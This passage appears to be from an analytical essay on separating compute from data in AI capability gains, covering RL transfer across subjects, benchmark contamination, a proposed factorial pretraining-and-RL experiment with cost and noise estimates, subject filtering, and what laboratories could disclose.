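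How well training carries over to other subjects also depends on the subject trained on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on each of four subjects and calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the other three. Training on mathematics raised the minimum in all three other subjects, by up to 25.9 points. Training on database queries in SQL lowered it by 4 points in mathematics, and no other subject helped much with SQL. But one founder had told Barber and Denain that mathematics transfers relatively poorly, so its value may depend on whether the target is another exam-like test or practical work.

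What a model is rewarded for can matter as much as the subject it is trained on. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) kept the number of training prompts and the optimiser fixed. Training on open-ended conversations, graded by a model that predicts human preferences, improved conversation and produced large gains in reasoning and programming. Training on problems with checkable answers improved reasoning but helped conversation much less. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that learned to look up information for itself while solving mathematics problems gained 1.7 points on a web-research test and 2.3 on a test of learning from supplied text. Models that received fixed reference material during training scored lower on the web-research test after RL than before it.

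### Games and other unfamiliar settings

Claude's progress at Pokémon, reportedly without training on it, is a popular example of transfer. The game tests planning and memory over many hours, which exam questions do not. But outsiders can't tell how unfamiliar the game was to Claude. Even if no RL task used Pokémon, the pretraining text almost certainly included walkthroughs, maps and discussions of strategy. Claude may also have practised tasks that involve reading a screen and choosing which button to press.

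Some of the progress could also come from the harness, which determines how the model receives the screen and stores notes. If the harness changed between two versions of Claude, better play doesn't necessarily mean the model improved.

A developer could also be honestly mistaken about what its model trained on, as the copied ZebraLogic puzzles show. To make the claim more informative, the developer could publish which kinds of games its training data includes and run old and new models with the same harness. It could also change the game's map, names and rules so that walkthroughs would no longer help.

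In small experiments, researchers can at least specify which settings the RL used. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), training a small Qwen model with RL on a puzzle about crossing a frozen lake also improved its performance at an alchemy game it hadn't trained on and in a simulated command line. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds modest gains in most unfamiliar settings, but also some large losses. After RL on BabyAI, a simple game of following instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a simulated shopping site fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Examples picked because the model improved, such as Pokémon, can't show how common such losses are.

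### New, private and dated questions

A model can't have memorised questions written after its training data ended. Keeping questions private also prevents memorisation, although outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test. But neither precaution stops a developer from training on questions of the same type, and a new question may still be a paraphrase of an old one.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show the limits of fresh questions using five benchmarks that Hugging Face adopted for its public leaderboard in 2024, partly to avoid contamination. Two of these were GPQA, which had restricted access, and MuSR, which was new. Newer models still scored about 1.5 points higher than older ones on each at equal compute. Both leads disappeared after all the models were trained on multiple-choice questions.

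Part of the lead remained on two other tests, falling from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. The remaining lead may be a real advantage, but the practice questions were also less similar to these tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

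Fresh questions therefore work best when the models being compared have also had equal practice. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If a developer's new data raises the score on one programming test but not on another, the gain is probably narrow. They favour benchmarks that draw new questions from a growing pool, because a fixed set becomes easier to duplicate as training data grows.

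### When training for the test is training for the job

Weak transfer matters less if developers can train models directly on most of what people want done. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own work and take it seriously, since a model can be useful even if it generalises only to tasks similar to its training data. They reply that developers should then admit that the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar problems, and that covering known tasks well may not be equivalent to handling new ones.

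Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar point with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, so the results didn't show who would win at sea level. The organisers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

How useful the training is depends on the skill tested. Learning to choose the right letter from a list is of little use outside exams, but learning to repair software for a benchmark also helps a model repair other software. A company gets the full benefit if its work resembles the training tasks, even if a researcher would consider the gain shallow. Companies with unusual procedures benefit less and may have to supply their own training tasks.

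## A combined experiment and what each view predicts

Most of the experiments so far vary either pretraining or reinforcement learning, but not both. Two studies from 2026 combine the two stages and come closer to separating the effects of compute from those of data.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, a model's pretraining loss closely predicted its score after a given amount of RL. Extra RL compute also raised scores more for models pretrained on more tokens. But each model was trained on its games only once, so more tokens meant both more compute and more games. The experiment therefore can't show whether the added compute or the added games made RL more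 productive.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, then compared two ways of improving it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text raised pretraining compute by 20%, while training a 4-billion-parameter model on the original text quadrupled it. The larger model scored higher on MATH before RL but gained no more from RL than the original model did. The model trained on the extra text gained much more. Targeted text can therefore matter more than model size for gains from RL, at least in one subject and with one set of RL tasks.

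### The design

The following design is a proposal, and nobody has run it. It crosses four factors and removes one subject, medicine, from half of the runs:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Models of 0.3, 1 and 3 billion parameters, at 50 tokens per parameter |
| Corpus | Old: C4, web text from April 2019. New: the 50-billion-token mixture that Bansal and colleagues used, 20% of it mathematics |
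| RL compute | Rollouts totalling 2% or 20% as many tokens as pretraining |
| RL tasks | 3,000 problems of 4 types; 75,000 of the same 4 types; 75,000 of 250 types |
| Medicine | Present, or removed from both corpus and tasks |

Each corpus supplies 50 billion different tokens. The smallest model trains on a random 15 billion of them, the middle one trains on all of them once, and the largest trains on all of them three times. Compute therefore rises ninefold from the middle model to the largest with no new text, which avoids the problem in the chess experiment. Three passes are few enough that repetition should do little harm.

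The architecture, optimiser, tokenizer and RL algorithm stay the same, and every answer has a limit of 1,000 tokens. The experimenters tune only the learning rate separately for each corpus. Before testing, every model gets the same short practice in answering each kind of question, using no medical examples. The experimenters also report every run. Bansal and colleagues found that RL failed with some random seeds on early checkpoints, and their main results include only the runs that worked.

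The runs without medicine measure how far a gain spreads. Take the rise in the medical score from the weakest set-up (small model, old corpus, little RL on few tasks) to the strongest. Then

transfer share = rise without medical training data / rise with it

If the score rises from 30 to 50 with medical data and from 30 to 40 without, the transfer share is 50%.

### What each view predicts

| Gains come | Trained subjects | Removed subject | Pass@k at k = 256 | Slope against compute |
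|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from compute | Rise almost as much on old data as on new | Rises with compute on either corpus | Rises with compute; new data adds little | Steep, and similar for old and new data |
| Mostly from data | Rise with new data at equal compute | Rises little, whatever the compute | Rises with new data; compute on old data adds little | Shallow for both, with new data higher |
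| Only from both together | Rise mainly when both change | Rises mainly with high compute and varied tasks | Rises mainly when both change | Much steeper with new data |

For the trained subjects, "compute" means both compute factors together and "data" means corpus and tasks together. The total gain splits into a part from compute alone, a part from data alone and an interaction, as in the earlier invented example. Each case predicts that its own part exceeds half of the total, so a 95% interval for that part entirely below half would refute it. All three could fail, as in the invented example, where no part reaches half.

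In the other columns, the compute view would fail if extra compute on the old data left pass@256 flat while new data raised it. The data view would fail if scores on the old data kept rising steeply with compute and reached the scores on the new data. The third view would fail if the two slopes were the same.

The column for the removed subject shows how far gains spread. Reed's claim that training yields piecemeal gains would be hard to defend if the transfer share were well above half. The opposite claim, that practice on enough varied tasks prepares a model for tasks it wasn't trained on, would be hard to defend if the share were near zero with 250 types of task and no higher at 3 billion parameters than at 0.3 billion.

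The pass@256 analysis needs separate compute figures for pretraining and RL, because a single total would hide differences in their effects. In the chess experiment, RL raised pass@1 at every model size but barely changed pass@16 in the larger models, where additional pretraining often raised it more.

### Runs and cost

The full design has 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, or 216 with three seeds each. These require only 36 pretraining runs and 108 RL runs, because several RL runs can start from the same pretrained model, and a checkpoint a tenth of the way through a long RL run can replace a separate short run.

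Pretraining takes 6ND operations. RL takes about 8N per rollout token, or 10N if training also consults a reference model, as Shen and colleagues' did. Without one, the costs are:

| Parameters | One pretraining run (FLOP) | One long RL run (FLOP) | All runs at this size (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 × 10²¹ |
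| 3 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 5.8 × 10²² |

The total is about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a public project, has already used a similar amount. It trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes of up to 1 billion parameters. The 75 largest runs alone used about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The pretraining experiments took roughly 820,000 H100 hours, which would cost about $2 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour.

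RL on small models uses chips inefficiently, so the proposed study could cost more per operation. Shen and colleagues needed about 160 hours on H200 chips to run 2,000 RL steps on a model with only 50 million parameters.

A reduced design would drop the 3-billion-parameter models and the set of 75,000 problems of 4 types. It would have 32 combinations, with 24 pretraining runs and 48 RL runs, and would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, 9% of the full design's compute. It couldn't separate the effect of the number of problems from the effect of their variety, but this is tolerable because earlier experiments found that variety matters more.

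### Whether the effects would stand out from the noise

Two runs that differ only in their random seed get different scores. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points across such runs at 1 billion parameters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test, the error people usually quote. Adding questions would reduce only the sampling error. Yet *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that running multiple seeds is uncommon in pretraining comparisons at 1 to 8 billion parameters.

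To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each side of a comparison needs about

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. RL can be very noisy. For a σ of 5 points, Verma gives 16 seeds per side to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2.

A factorial design uses runs efficiently because every run counts in every comparison. The reduced design pretrains 12 models on each corpus, which is enough to detect a corpus effect of at least 2.3 points if σ is 2 points. An interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, so it would have to be at least 4.6 points. The 10-point interaction in the invented example would be obvious, but a 3-point interaction would probably go undetected.

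The effect of the RL tasks is harder to detect. With 24 runs per task set and a σ of 5, the smallest detectable effect is about 4 points, while new tasks added only 2 to 3.5 points in the experiments with models that had levelled off. Starting the runs on both task sets from the same pretrained models removes the noise from pretraining but not from RL.

The transfer share is noisier still. If the medical score rises by 10 points with medical data and by 5 without, the share is 50%. But if each average comes from three runs and σ is 2, the 95% interval runs from roughly 15% to 85%. Using twelve runs for each average would halve the interval's width.

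### Quieter measurements

A better measure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, each divided by the average score. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise predicted fairly well how often small models ranked two corpora in the same order as large ones (a correlation of 0.79), but neither signal nor noise did so alone.

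The largest improvement came from measuring how probable the model finds the correct answer, in bits per byte of text, instead of counting right answers. These are their results for predicting the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models from models of 150 million:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Pairs ranked correctly, usual score (%) | Pairs ranked correctly, bits per byte (%) |
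|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Minerva | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |

By the usual score, the two mathematics tests did no better than chance. The improvement on them may be partly due to an easier target. Magnusson and colleagues found that answer probabilities in small models could predict which large model would give the right answers more probability, but still not which would get more mathematics problems right.

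Bits per byte therefore suits the comparisons between corpora, where small differences matter, but the study would still need ordinary accuracy and pass@256 to measure what the models can do. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints, which needs no further training, also raised the share of correct rankings from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 benchmarks.

### What a filter leaves behind

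Nobody can remove a whole subject from a corpus cleanly. Medicine, for example, turns up in news reports, novels and biology papers. GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray French phrases in its English training documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from an educational web corpus while trying to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered data. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute. Removing individual tokens instead made it equivalent to an unfiltered model trained with over 7,000 times less compute.

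A 30-fold reduction would be too small for the proposed study. The 3-billion-parameter model would still match the medical knowledge of an ordinary model pretrained with 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than three times the budget of the smallest model in the design. Leaked text would make its medical score rise with compute, and the experimenters would mistake this for transfer, so they should remove tokens.

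Larger runs also need more accurate filters. If 5% of the text is medical and the filter misses 1% of that, the smallest model trains on 7.5 million medical tokens and the largest on 75 million. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites data-poisoning research in which the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed about the same as models grew. The experimenters could estimate the effect of the missed text by adding known amounts of medical text back to a few of the smallest runs and measuring how much the score rises.

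Synthetic text is harder to clean. A model that knew medicine may have written part of the new corpus, and its choice of examples and explanations could reflect that knowledge in ways that no filter for medical words would catch.

Cleanly removing a subject from the training data also removes facts that a model can't deduce through general skill, such as the name of a drug it has never read about. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored at about chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The test should therefore have a second version that supplies the relevant facts with each question. A model that fails the first version but passes the second has transferred its reasoning but lacks the knowledge.

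### Why the result might reverse at scale

Even a clear result at 3 billion parameters might not hold for a frontier model. In DataDecide, the ranking of corpora at 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80% of pairwise comparisons at 1 billion, and eight methods of extrapolating scaling laws did no better. The 1-billion-parameter models used about 50 times as much compute as the 150-million-parameter ones, whereas 10²⁶ FLOP is 37,000 times the compute of the largest model in the proposed design. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests substitutes for benchmark scores on the same corpora, with models as small as 4 million parameters, but its target models also have 1 billion parameters.

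Some reversals come from the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus and on a version with more duplicates removed. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which corpus produced the better model. Developers tune these settings for their large runs, so comparing corpora on small models at one fixed setting can lead them to choose the wrong one. With a very low learning rate, the small model's results put 23 data recipes in nearly the same order as results from tuned 1-billion-parameter models (rank correlation above 0.95).

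Other reversals are real. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared repeating a text 24 and 36 times. Repeating it 36 times gave the lower loss at 35 million parameters, but repeating it 24 times gave the lower loss at 80 million. An option that is behind at a small size overtakes the other if it improves enough faster with scale to make up the gap. Suppose the new corpus leads by 4 points at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but each tenfold increase in compute adds 3 points on the new corpus and 4 on the old. The lead disappears at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the budgets of frontier models.

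The proposed study couldn't detect such a small difference in slope. With a σ of 2 points, its standard error is about 1.6 points per tenfold increase in the reduced design and 0.8 in the full one. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the effect of filtering depended only mildly on scale between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which is somewhat reassuring. But that range is narrow, and Mohri and colleagues did find such a reversal.

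The experimenters can at least check their extrapolation by using results from the two smaller sizes to predict the result for every combination at 3 billion parameters, and publishing those predictions before training the larger models. If the predictions failed over a ninefold increase in compute, there would be no good basis for extending the trend to a frontier model.

### What laboratories could publish

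Frontier developers could answer much of the question without releasing any text or tasks. The most useful results to disclose would come from an ablation by data vintage, in which a developer trains this year's method on both this year's corpus and last year's. Four runs, at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP on each corpus, would take 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2% of the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The developer could publish only each run's scores on several benchmarks, with an estimate of how much scores vary between random seeds. Those scores would give the compute-driven and data-driven gains from pretraining, and the interaction between them, at a scale no public experiment has reached.

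For reinforcement learning, a developer could publish the number of tasks and task types in each subject, the average number of passes, and RL compute separately from pretraining compute. Outsiders could then check whether scores rose most in the subjects that gained the most tasks. Companies may consider these counts commercially sensitive because they reveal what a company is working on. Rounded figures released a year late would still be useful, and an outside evaluator such as METR could check the exact figures in confidence.

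Developers could also report scores on subjects they left out of training. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has come close to doing this. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the new model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new model has the same base as K3, and the main difference is that it had much more RL, across hundreds of task domains.

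By the earlier definition, the transfer share is 48/57.5, or 83%. This is a striking figure for a frontier-scale model, but it doesn't measure transfer to a subject new to the model, because the shared base's pretraining data probably included plenty about hacking. Ordinary programming tasks also train many of the same skills, and the filter may have missed some cyberattack material. The figure would be easier to interpret if Moonshot published how many tasks it removed, an estimate of how many its filter missed, and both versions' scores on a subject further from programming.
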